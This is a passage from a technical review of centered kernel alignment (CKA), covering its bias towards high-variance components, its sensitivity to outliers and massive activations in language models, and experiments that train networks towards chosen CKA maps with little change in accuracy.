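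The table covers one layer and one probe task. Ding and colleagues extended the test to five layers and ten seeds, and found that CKA followed the loss of probe accuracy less closely than the other two measures did (rank correlations were 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA). A probe also shows only what a classifier can read from a representation, which may differ from what the rest of the network uses. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* instead disables groups of units and measures the change in the network's own performance.

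The specificity criterion also needed refinement. Ding and colleagues looked at 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned, each with a different seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed alike on familiar data, but their accuracy on a test set of misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Models that differ only in their seed can therefore function differently, and a measure that ignored all differences between seeds would miss this.

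### Optimising artificial data towards brain recordings

Deletion tests show what a copy of a representation can lose and still score highly on CKA against the original. Cloos and colleagues instead asked how much a dataset must have in common with a brain recording to score highly. They used the same five sets of monkey recordings as in their test of single components.

| Brain area | Experiment | Neurons | Rows (n) |
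|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | Judging the colour or motion of dots | 727 | 1,080 |
| Frontal eye field | Judging the colour or motion of dots | 1,220 | 462 |
| Primary motor cortex | Reaching from a centre point to targets | 141 | 3,910 |
| Inferior temporal cortex | Viewing images of objects | 168 | 3,200 |
| Visual areas V1 and V2 | Viewing textures and noise | 205 | 270 |

When a recording had several time bins, each combination of time bin and condition (or trial) became a row. For the prefrontal cortex, 15 time bins and 72 conditions gave 1,080 rows.

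The decoding tests used the two experiments with dots. A cue indicated whether the monkey should attend to the colour or the motion of a field of moving dots and ignore the other. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The four task variables, each with two values, were the colour, the direction of motion, the cue and the response.

Cloos and colleagues started with a matrix Y of random Gaussian numbers, the same shape as the recording X. They calculated the score between X and Y, along with its gradient, which measures how the score would change if each entry of Y changed slightly. They then adjusted every entry a little in the direction that raised the score, and repeated these steps many times. Along the way, they trained linear classifiers to read the four task variables from Y, and tested them on experimental conditions left out of the training.

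When Y reached a CKA of 0.9 with the frontal eye field recording, all four variables were still harder to decode from Y than from the recording. Decoding was not necessarily at chance, and further optimisation of any of the measures eventually brought it above chance. But Cloos and colleagues found that even close to the maximum CKA, decoding from Y was still worse than decoding from the recording. With the angular Procrustes score, decoding from Y matched the recording at a score near 0.9.

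Linear regression was no more reliable than CKA. Cloos and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and scored its predictions on held-out conditions. Artificial data could still score highly while encoding the colour of the dots less well than the neurons did. For some penalty strengths, this happened even at scores near 1.

The comparison at 0.9 is somewhat unfair to CKA because the two scores use different scales. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of 0.988, while a CKA of 0.9 would be only 0.71 on an angular scale. But the difference in scale can't fully explain the shortfall in the frontal eye field, which persisted when CKA was close to 1.

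### The order in which components appeared

Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimisation copied the largest components first. They initially tested this on a simple reference dataset with two components, which encoded the monkey's choice and the strength of the dots' motion. Y captured the larger component first under every measure. It captured the smaller one well before the end of the optimisation with the Procrustes score, but only at high scores with regression, CKA and angular CKA. When the two components had equal variance, Y captured both at about the same time under every measure.

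The recordings gave the same result. Components appeared in Y roughly in order of variance, and a given small component appeared only at a higher score under CKA than under Procrustes. Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same component variances, and the curves hardly changed. So the order depended on how the variance was distributed and had little to do with what the neurons encoded.

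In the recordings from the dot experiments, decoding all the task variables requires at least several components. Decoding was poor at high CKA because Y already contained the component that dominates the score, but not yet the ones that encode the task variables.

Gradient ascent may itself favour large components, and Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their results mix the effects of the optimiser and the measure. This affects the conclusions about order, but not the finding that datasets with a CKA of 0.9 and poor decoding exist, because the optimiser produced such datasets.

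Good decoding doesn't prove that two codes are the same, either. In the prefrontal dataset, the cue was easier to decode from artificial data with a Procrustes score of 0.9 than from the recording. Removing low-variance components from the recording improved its decoding slightly, but the artificial data still gave better decoding, so noise in the recording does not fully explain the difference.

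### Why no fixed threshold marks a good score

Cloos and colleagues found no single score above which a model has captured what matters in a recording. The threshold depends on the dataset and the measure. For task variables to be as easy to decode as they are from the neurons, an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 may be enough for the prefrontal dataset, but the frontal eye field dataset requires more than 0.8.

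Cloos and colleagues made a reference dataset without task information by averaging each neuron's activity over all the conditions. This leaves only the time course common to every trial, so nobody could tell the colour of the dots or the monkey's answer from it. They compared this average with the full recording, and the scores differed greatly between measures. For Procrustes, the score was close to the point at which task information began to appear in the artificial data, while for regression it was further away. A model that scores below this reference has done no better than the shared time course alone.

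The variance formula shows how much of a recording's variance a model can miss and still have a high CKA. If a model exactly reproduces only the recording's largest component, the table gives the share of total variance it misses at a given CKA. The missing variance can be in one component or split equally among twenty.

| CKA | Variance missing, in one component | Variance missing, in twenty equal components |
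|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 33% | 68% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 12% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 4% | 17% |

A model with a CKA of 0.90 could lack two thirds of the variance in the recording. A model that has every component with some noise added can get the same score. Only a score of exactly 1 guarantees that nothing is missing for the inputs tested, because the two centred Gram matrices are then proportional. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that high linear CKA also implies high Procrustes and ridge similarity, but those measures also depend on variance, so they can still be high when a task variable with little variance is missing.

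### Where trained networks put what they compute

These experiments matter more because networks can give important variables little variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to report two independent properties of a string of binary inputs. A weighted sum of the inputs determined the easy property, while the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, even though the last step was the same kind of yes-or-no decision for both.

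Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to test the consequences of this imbalance. The network that computed both properties looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks, even though the networks trained on easy tasks couldn't solve the hard ones.

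*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the original experiments, which used RSA with Euclidean distances, not CKA. Those distances depend on variance much as CKA does, so CKA should have a similar bias.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn easy properties first. Training the network on the hard property beforehand narrowed the gap. Another part arises because networks can compute a nonlinear property in many ways. Two networks can solve the same problem with intermediate steps that no linear map converts into one another, which lowers their similarity even if their answers agree.

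### Evidence that CKA follows behaviour

CKA does track how similarly models behave when the models differ broadly. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. They trained linear classifiers on each model's representations and measured how similar the predictions were for every pair of models. These behavioural similarities correlated with linear CKA at 0.66 on average, but at only 0.30 with a regression measure that neuroscientists often use.

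The set included untrained networks. The behavioural measures clearly separated these from trained networks, but were mostly poor at separating types of architecture. Much of the 0.66 could therefore come from the contrast between trained and untrained networks, and Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences.

Studies of language models have found similar results. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It used CKA to measure how deep into the network these prompts changed the representations in 17 models. Models with deeper changes also varied their wording more from prompt to prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.76, or 0.65 when prompts that dictate a format were excluded. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), higher CKA between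 language models predicted higher mutual information when they composed haiku together.

Given these correlations, CKA is a reasonable guide to which models will behave alike overall. But a high score can still accompany a large loss of accuracy on a particular task, as with the truncated BERT.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) come closer to explaining what CKA tracks. They measured how well a rotation and a rescaling could reconstruct one layer from another, in both directions, and took the worse of the two results. In simple fully connected networks, CKA agreed closely with this reconstruction score (R² = 0.94). The score is the share of variance explained, so, like CKA, it is a poor measure of whether two layers share a variable that carries hardly any variance.

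Almudévar and Ortega also prove that if each representation can be recovered from the other without loss, both support the same tasks. They tested this in practice by passing one layer's output through a learned map into the remaining layers of another network. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability of keeping more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity worked just as well. The test is a favourable case for a measure based on variance, because the networks were image classifiers tested on image classes, and a classifier's largest components often encode those classes.

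### What a high CKA says about a brain area

Evidence from Cloos and colleagues suggests that a high CKA between a model and recordings from a brain area supports only the claim that the model reproduces the area's dominant patterns of activity. Neuroscientists often go further, comparing several models and concluding that the best-scoring one works most like that area. In the prefrontal cortex, much of the dominant pattern may be a time course that is the same whatever the monkey sees or decides. A model could match that time course without distinguishing red dots from green ones.

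Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on the two dot tasks and compared them with the recordings. The networks that scored as most like the brain differed depending on whether the measure was CKA, regression or Procrustes. The choice of measure also affected whether the networks did better than the average time course, and whether they did as well as one group of neurons compared with another from the same recording.

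Raising CKA through training doesn't necessarily make representations more alike on new data. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports an attempt to make neural representations from different subjects more alike by adding a similarity term to the training objective. This raised CKA within training batches, but as the weight on the term rose from 0 to 30, agreement between subjects on held-out data, measured by RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

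In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) found that CKA can also miss differences in how networks divide work among their neurons. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and, in half of them, added a training term that pushed units to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds of network reached about 98.5% accuracy. Average CKA was 0.976 both among the ordinary networks and between the ordinary and specialised ones. Yet in the specialised networks, the sets of units used for different digits overlapped less, and accuracy on heavily blurred digits was lower (28% against 32%).

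The difference on blurred digits is small, and a measure unaffected by rotations can't be expected to show which unit does what. Bertram and colleagues give a stronger example from mouse visual cortex. They picked subsets of neurons that either covered the whole range of response types or came from a few clusters of similar neurons. The correlation-based scores, including CKA, stayed close to their maximum for both kinds. But for responses to striped patterns, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with the clustered neurons.

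To claim that a model matches a brain area in function, one should therefore also check that the relevant task variables can be decoded about equally well from both. Another option is to compare decisions directly. *Quantifying the similarity of neural representations using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) does this for image models and macaque visual cortex by predicting behaviour from each system's representation and comparing the predictions trial by trial.

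### Whether CKA was ever meant to detect this

A defender of CKA can reply that it summarises a representation's overall geometry, so nobody should expect it to reveal one small task dimension. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) makes this reply precise by showing that CKA measures the agreement between optimal linear decoders with a particular kind of regularisation.

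If we assign a random target value to each of the n inputs and call the list of targets z, a linear decoder with a very strong penalty on its weights makes predictions proportional to XXᵀz from the centred representation X, and to YYᵀz from Y. Averaging the dot product of the two sets of predictions over all random targets gives tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which is the numerator of CKA up to a constant. Dividing by the typical size of the predictions gives CKA.

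CKA averages over every task one could define on the inputs, so no single task has much influence. The strong penalty also scales each prediction by the variance of the component it relies on, so predictions from low-variance components shrink the most. A probe uses a weaker penalty and can easily recover a variable from such a component.

The reply succeeds when the question is about dominant structure, such as matching layers between networks or separating trained from untrained models. For example, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used brain imaging to map how regions of the human cortex align while people view scenes, first with RSA and then with CKA. The two sets of regional scores correlated at 0.91, and both showed the same two processing streams. A small task variable missing from one region would hardly affect a conclusion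 of that kind.

CKA also works well when the small components are mostly noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer in their two-property network must be irrelevant to behaviour, because the network has only two outputs.

But the reply doesn't fit the BERT result well, because Ding and colleagues removed about 745 dimensions, which eliminated more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. It also doesn't defend the claim that a model works like the frontal eye field, because the experiment was designed to study colour, motion, cue and response. If a conclusion depends on a particular variable, that variable's variance relative to the other components determines whether CKA could have detected its absence. Researchers can measure this variance before they compute the score.

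## How a few displaced points change the score

A few inputs far from the mean can produce a component large enough to dominate the score. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, and linear CKA squares the variance, so an input's weight grows with the fourth power of its distance. Among 10,000 inputs, one at a hundred times the usual distance can contribute more to the score than all the others combined.

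Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far the score falls under subset translation, which means moving some of the points in a representation by the same vector while the rest stay in place.

### The subset-translation theorem

Let X be a centred representation. We pick a set S of points to leave alone, which make up a fraction ρ of the total, and move every other point a distance c in one direction. The result is Y. As c grows without limit, the linear CKA between X and Y approaches

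ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖x̄_S‖² / mean(‖x‖²) × √PR

where x̄_S is the mean of the points in S, mean(‖x‖²) is the average squared length of all the points in X, and PR is the participation ratio of X.

The first factor depends only on what fraction of the points stay in place. It is 1 when half of the points stay and close to 0 when very few do.

The second factor measures how far apart the two groups already were. Because X is centred, the mean of S and the mean of the moved points lie on opposite sides of the origin, unless both are at the origin, in which case the limit is 0. If the gap between the groups was already the main feature of X, widening it changes little and the limit is high.

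The third factor lies between 1 and √d. For a given total variance, a higher participation ratio means a smaller sum of squared variances, so the gap between the groups makes up a larger part of that sum.

The direction of the move does not appear in the formula. The theorem also holds for any split of the points, and swapping the roles of the two groups gives the same limit.

We can check this with the four-input example by leaving inputs 1 and 2 of [x, y] in place and moving inputs 3 and 4. Half the points stay, their mean is (1, 0), the average squared length is 2 and the participation ratio is 2. The limit is 1 × 1/2 × 1.41 = 0.71. This equals the CKA between [x, y] and x alone, because only the grouping in x remains once inputs 3 and 4 are far away.

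### Deriving the limit

Davari and colleagues prove the theorem by expanding the sum over all pairs of inputs and keeping the highest powers of c. There is also a shorter route. After centring, each moved point has shifted by cρ and each point in S by −c(1 − ρ). If a is the list of n numbers with ρ for every moved point and −(1 − ρ) for every point in S, and v is the direction of the move, then

Y = X + c·avᵀ

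For large c the second term swamps the first, so the Gram matrix of Y approaches c²aaᵀ, which has a single component. The factor c² cancels, and CKA becomes

‖Xᵀa‖² / ( ‖a‖² · ‖XXᵀ‖ )

The product Xᵀa is the sum of the rows of X weighted by a. The rows of X sum to zero, so the moved rows sum to minus the sum of the rows in S, and Xᵀa = −nρ·x̄_S. Its squared length is n²ρ²‖x̄_S‖². The squared length of a is nρ(1 − ρ). ‖XXᵀ‖ is n times the square root of the sum of squared variances, which equals n·mean(‖x‖²)/√PR by the definition of the participation ratio. Combining these three quantities gives the theorem.

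The limit is small when the mean of S lies near the overall mean, as it does if we choose S at random. Averaged over random choices, the limit is √PR/(n − 1) regardless of the size of S, so moving a random half of the points far enough lowers the score as much, on average, as moving one. Davari and colleagues expect the limit to be small in practice partly because weight decay, a standard training penalty, keeps activations small, but shrinking every activation reduces the top and bottom of the second factor equally and so leaves that factor unchanged.

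### One outlier among thousands

If only one point x̂ moves, the limit is

1/(n − 1) × ‖x̂‖² / mean(‖x‖²) × √PR

Suppose a representation has n = 10,000 points and a participation ratio of 25. If one point of typical length is moved farther and farther away, the linear CKA between the original and altered representations approaches 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved.

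An infinite distance is unrealistic, so it matters how quickly the score falls. The calculation is simple if the point moves in a direction that the representation doesn't use. Let the typical length be 1, and write G for ‖XXᵀ‖, which is n/√PR. The move adds c²aaᵀ to the Gram matrix, and for large n

CKA ≈ (G² + c²) / ( G · √(G² + 2c² + c⁴) )

The table gives the results for a participation ratio of 25.

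| Distance moved by one point | CKA, n = 500 | CKA, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 45 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The score is about 0.71 when c² equals G, so the distance needed to reach that score grows with the square root of n. A single outlier can therefore change the score much more easily in a study with 500 inputs than in one with 10,000.

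The score falls so steeply because a displaced point's contribution to the sum of squared variances grows with the fourth power of its distance. With n = 10,000, a point at distance 45 adds only 0.2 to a total variance of 1. But if the original variance is spread over 25 equal components of 0.04 each, the square of 0.2 equals the sum of the other 25 squares.

Outliers can also raise the score. Suppose two unrelated representations of the same 10,000 inputs each have a participation ratio of 25. Their CKA is about 0.003. If one input then moves to a distance of 100 in both, the two Gram matrices have a very large entry in the same position, and CKA rises to about 0.96. The input doesn't have to move in the same direction in both representations, because rotating a representation doesn't change CKA.

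### Shifts that a classifier ignores

Some subset translations have no effect on what a linear classifier does. Suppose a flat boundary separates S from the other points, so that a weighted sum w · x is at most k for points in S and above k for the rest. We now move the rest in a direction v at right angles to w. Since w · v = 0,

w · (x + cv) = w · x

Every point stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it, so the same classifier works on both versions. Yet the CKA between them falls towards the limit in the theorem. The shift also leaves the output of a network's next layer unchanged if that layer's weights are at right angles to v. When a layer has hundreds of units but separates only ten classes, many directions meet this condition.

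Davari and colleagues consider two representations meaningfully similar if the same boundaries separate their classes with equally wide margins, because wide margins are associated with good performance on new data. Linear CKA does not measure this. The researchers also found that a network trained to change its own CKA scores displaced part of one class, although its training did not specify this.

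### Tests on cubes and on CIFAR-10

In the first test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube shifted by 1.1 along the first axis. They then moved all the points in the second cube together in a random direction, so the points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another.

Linear CKA with the original quickly dropped below 0.2. By the theorem, the limit is about 0.11, because the distance from each cube's centre to the overall mean is small compared with the length of a typical point. By the same calculation, the score falls to 0.2 at a distance of about 11, less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube.

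RBF CKA also dropped below 0.2 when the bandwidth σ was equal to the median distance between points or half of it. When σ was 0.2 times the median, the score did not change, but this stability is probably trivial. At that bandwidth, two points a median distance apart have a similarity of about 4 in a million, and nearly all pairs in these 1,000-dimensional cubes are about that far apart. Each point is therefore similar only to itself before and after the move, so the two Gram matrices are almost identical however the points are arranged. This bandwidth also did worse than wider ones in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

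The theorem covers only linear CKA. Davari and colleagues suggest extending it to CKA with a Gaussian kernel, because a Gaussian similarity is a dot product in another, implicit space. A translation in that space should have the same effect, but finding the corresponding change in the original space would be harder.

For a more realistic test, they trained the small convolutional network of Kornblith and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and recorded the activations of its last layer before the output for 10,000 training images. A support vector machine found boundaries between these activations that classified about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved the activations for all the images of one class in a direction that did not cross these boundaries, and repeated this for each of the ten classes.

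The average CKA quickly dropped to around 0, while a single classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. The lowest CKA depends on how the classes were arranged beforehand. If the ten class means were equally far apart, the theorem would allow it to be as high as 1/3, and scatter within the classes could only lower it.

Davari and colleagues also moved one image at a time and averaged the results over ten images. They tested distances up to 5,000, and CKA again became very low, but only at much greater distances than before. This confirms that one image in 10,000 can determine the score, but a network would have to represent that image very differently from the rest.

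### Images that create blocks in CKA maps

Some trained networks represent a few inputs very differently from the rest. The bright blocks in the CKA maps of wide or deep image classifiers come from a dominant first component. In their 2022 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues traced that component to a small group of images. When they measured each test image's position along the component, most images were close together, but some were orders of magnitude further out than the median.

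The same few images stood out in every layer of the block. The first component in each layer mostly separates these images from the rest, which explains why the layers score as nearly identical. Networks without a block had no such group.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the most extreme images and recomputing the maps. The block disappeared in all three copies of a 164-layer network when they left out the top 10%, and in one copy when they left out only the top 1%. In a sample of 128 test images, a wide network had 14 dominant images and a deep one had 2. The maps used debiased CKA, so correcting for finite samples does not protect against outliers.

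The dominant images in each copy shared a background colour, such as blue or white. Nguyen and colleagues made plain images in the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel. In the copy whose dominant images were blue, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, and plain white images produced much smaller ones. The other copy showed the opposite pattern. In networks trained on scans of lymph-node tissue, the dominant images had a distinctly pink background.

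The CKA between layers of one of these networks is close to 1 because the layers share outliers, and the CKA between two copies stays low because their outliers differ.

Changing the kernel alters the blocks but does not remove the cause. Nguyen and colleagues compared three kernels:

- The linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks, because the similarities among dominant images outweighed everything else.
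- The cosine kernel, which ignores the length of each row, still separated the dominant images from the others because they point in a different direction.
- The RBF kernel treated each dominant image as unlike every other image, including the other dominant ones, because they lie at different distances along that direction.

With all three kernels, removing the dominant images removed the blocks.

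Blocks appear when a network is large relative to its training set. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2020 that narrower networks develop them when trained on less data. The blocks form early in training. Some of the final map's structure is visible after one pass through the training data, although the images that cause them keep changing until much later.

### Massive activations in language models

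Language models displace certain tokens (words or word fragments) much further than image classifiers displace images. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few values in these models that were thousands of times larger than the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values they examined were massive. The largest was about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2.

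These values appeared in two fixed channels, only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of". Their size hardly varied with the text.

If each row of the representation matrix is one token, this is a subset translation, because the first token of every text has moved by nearly the same vector. Suppose the texts are 512 tokens long, the other tokens' vectors have a typical norm of 1, and the participation ratio without the shift is 25. Moving the first tokens by a distance of 10 lowers the CKA with the unshifted version to about 0.7. Adding more texts doesn't change this, because the moved tokens remain 1/512 of the total. If two unrelated models both moved their first tokens by 100, their CKA would be above 0.999.

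Actual displacements are often larger. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the length of the first token's vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models. They also proved that the first component's share, measured before centring, is at least M/(M + R), where M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 511 others, this lower bound is about 99.95%.

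To test the cause, researchers stopped one part of LLaMA3-8B's first layer from adding to the first token's vector. The vector was then at most twice as long as the others, and the variance no longer collapsed into one component.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the final layers gradually cancel massive activations with values of the opposite sign. A token-level CKA map of such a model should therefore show one large block of high scores through the middle layers and low scores between that block and the layers at either end, even if the representations of the other tokens change steadily throughout.

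Whether this happens depends on which tokens a study includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) recorded activations at selected words in 25 models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and the largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and dimensionality declined gradually.

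But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large first-token activations in almost every layer of the same Llama model. The results probably differ because Llama adds a special marker before each text, and Li and Subramani measured only words. In models without such a marker, the first word can have these very large activations.

The effect depends on which tokens the rows represent. If every row is the first token of a different text, the shift is nearly the same for all rows and centring removes it. Using only the last token, as Liu and colleagues did for their chat models, usually leaves out the shifted tokens. Averaging over all the tokens in a text is riskier, because the first token then adds a fixed vector divided by the length of the text. Texts of different lengths therefore shift by different amounts, and the largest component may mostly reflect length.

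Massive activations are different from outlier dimensions, which *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) defines as channels with extreme values for most inputs. Centring removes the constant part of those values, so outlier dimensions affect CKA only to the extent that their values vary across inputs. Studies that remove high-variance channels before computing CKA may be removing either kind.

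### Whether the sensitivity is a fault

Moving a point far away really does change the geometry. In the example with n = 10,000, a point at distance 100 accounts for half the variance, because its squared distance from the mean equals the sum of all the other points' squared distances. A measure of overall geometry should change in response. Normalised Bures similarity also falls, but only to 0.71, compared with 0.20 for CKA.

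The objection is that people rarely use CKA to study total variance. They usually want to know whether two networks treat inputs the same way. Changing the output for one input in 10,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A linear regression could also recover the original representation exactly from the moved copy, because the point moved in a direction in which the other points don't vary. As a measure of how differently the networks treat inputs, a drop in CKA from 1 to 0.20 is far out of proportion to the change.

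Davari and colleagues say they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on work that uses it, and that some of these transformations may never arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet, and they recommend using several measures together.

In image classifiers, the high CKA between layers in a block was only partly misleading. The background colours are real properties of the dataset, and the layers are partly redundant. Nguyen and colleagues found that probes improved little from layer to layer inside a block, and that deleting some of its layers barely affected accuracy.

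However, a network doesn't need the dominant component to perform well. In the follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues penalised networks during training whenever the first principal component of a layer exceeded 20% of its variance. The blocks disappeared from the CKA maps, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, for example from 74.0% to 75.2% for a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100. Two networks can have very different CKA maps and nearly the same accuracy.

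Language models depend on their massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that two small models still developed them even when each was designed with a separate, protected channel for its answer.

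Yet replacing the massive values with their averages left the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B at 69%. The massive values act as constants, so they carry almost no information about the meaning of a particular text. A CKA near 1 between two models may show only that both have such a constant at the first token. Most current language models also rescale each token's vector before a layer processes it, so the extreme length that dominates the score never reaches the next layer.

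Researchers can check for this problem by taking the Gram matrix they have already computed and dividing an input's squared diagonal entry by the sum of all squared entries. The result is the share of that sum that comes from that input alone. For the point at distance 100, the share is 96%. If a few inputs have large shares, it makes sense to report CKA both with and without them. For language models, researchers can also leave out the first token or scale every row to the same length. In the example with 512 tokens per text, scaling reduces the first tokens' share of the variance to about 0.2%.

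## Changing the score on purpose while behaviour stays the same

Besides moving points by hand, Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce CKA maps they chose. In most cases accuracy barely changed. Networks that perform equally well can therefore have very different maps, which complicates using a CKA map as evidence of how a network works.

### Training towards a chosen map

The procedure starts with a trained network and a target map, which gives the CKA score that each pair of layers should have. Davari and colleagues then continue training the network on the sum of two losses:

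total loss = distillation loss + λ × map loss

The distillation loss compares the network's current outputs with its original outputs for the same images, and rises as they diverge. The map loss compares the current CKA map M with the target T, entry by entry:

map loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

For a small gap, the ln cosh of the gap is about half its square, and for larger gaps it grows more slowly than the square of the gap. Gradient descent can reduce this loss because CKA changes smoothly with the activations. Neither loss specifies how the activations should change.

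The weight λ sets how much the map matters relative to the outputs. It starts at 500, so a gap of 0.1 in one entry of the map adds about 2.5 to the total loss. The procedure regularly checks validation accuracy during training. If accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen tolerance, the procedure multiplies λ by 0.8, which shifts the emphasis back to the outputs. Otherwise it divides λ by 0.8 to give the map more weight.

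### Accuracy after the manipulation

The main test used a network with eight convolutional layers that classified 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Davari and colleagues trained it for 30 more passes through the data with each of three aims, which were high CKA between the first and last layers, high CKA between all layers, and low CKA between all layers. They repeated this with RBF CKA at three bandwidths and with a small vision Transformer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and bandwidths as fractions of the median distance between inputs.

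| Network and measure | Original | First and last layers alike | All layers alike | All layers unlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

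Making layers more alike never raised the error rate by more than 0.6 percentage points, but making them less alike sometimes raised it further. With RBF CKA at σ = 0.4, the error rate rose from 14.1% to 18.3%, nearly a third more mistakes, and the Transformer's rose by a similar proportion. Behaviour therefore did not stay the same in those two cases.

Accuracy on clean test images could hide other damage, so Davari and colleagues also tested the convolutional network on images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The original network averaged 66.0% accuracy, and the three manipulated versions averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%. When the researchers replaced the distillation loss, which was meant to preserve the original outputs, with ordinary training on the correct labels, accuracy on clean images was still 85.4% to 85.6%.

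The same method can turn a CKA map into a picture. Davari and colleagues used drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as target maps. The resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and the networks' accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%. The match was not exact because they allowed only a small loss of accuracy. Allowing a larger loss gave a closer match but a less accurate network.

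### Giving wide networks the map of a thin one

The drawings show how flexible a map is, but they don't look like research findings. Researchers had, however, used the bright blocks in the maps of very wide networks to draw conclusions about how width affects what a network learns. In a more serious test involving these blocks, Davari and colleagues used the map of a thin network as the target for wider networks of the same design. They tested ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, and a simpler convolutional design in the style of VGG.

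| Design | Width relative to the thin network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 2 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| VGG style | 2 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| VGG style | 4 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| VGG style | 8 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| VGG style | 10 | 92.3 | 92.0 |

The blocks typical of wide networks disappeared, and the new ResNet maps were nearly identical to the thin network's map. A wide network can therefore be accurate without the blocks, as Nguyen and colleagues had also found.

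The VGG-style networks also show that models with similar CKA maps can differ in accuracy. The thin network was 85.9% accurate, while the widest was 92.0% accurate after its map had been changed to resemble the thin network's.

The new maps did not depend on the images used to create them. Davari and colleagues fed scans of lymph-node tissue to the ResNet-34 networks, which had been trained only on CIFAR-10. The maps of the manipulated wide networks still resembled the thin network's map.

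### What changed inside the network

To see how the training had raised CKA between all layers, Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer's activations for the test images along the first two principal components. In the original network, the ten classes formed one cluster around the origin that extended about 40 units in each direction. In the manipulated network, many images of a single class had moved far from the rest, some by more than 100 units.

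This is a subset translation, the change their theorem covers, and it emerged even though the training did not explicitly aim to move points. If the same images are separated from the rest in every layer, they would raise the CKA scores, as they do in ordinary networks with bright blocks. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the plot covered only one layer.

Debiased CKA does not prevent this manipulation. Davari and colleagues computed all these maps with an unbiased estimator of HSIC, averaged over small batches of images. Such an estimator corrects the error from using a finite set of inputs, but the manipulation changes the representations themselves, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would give the manipulated value.

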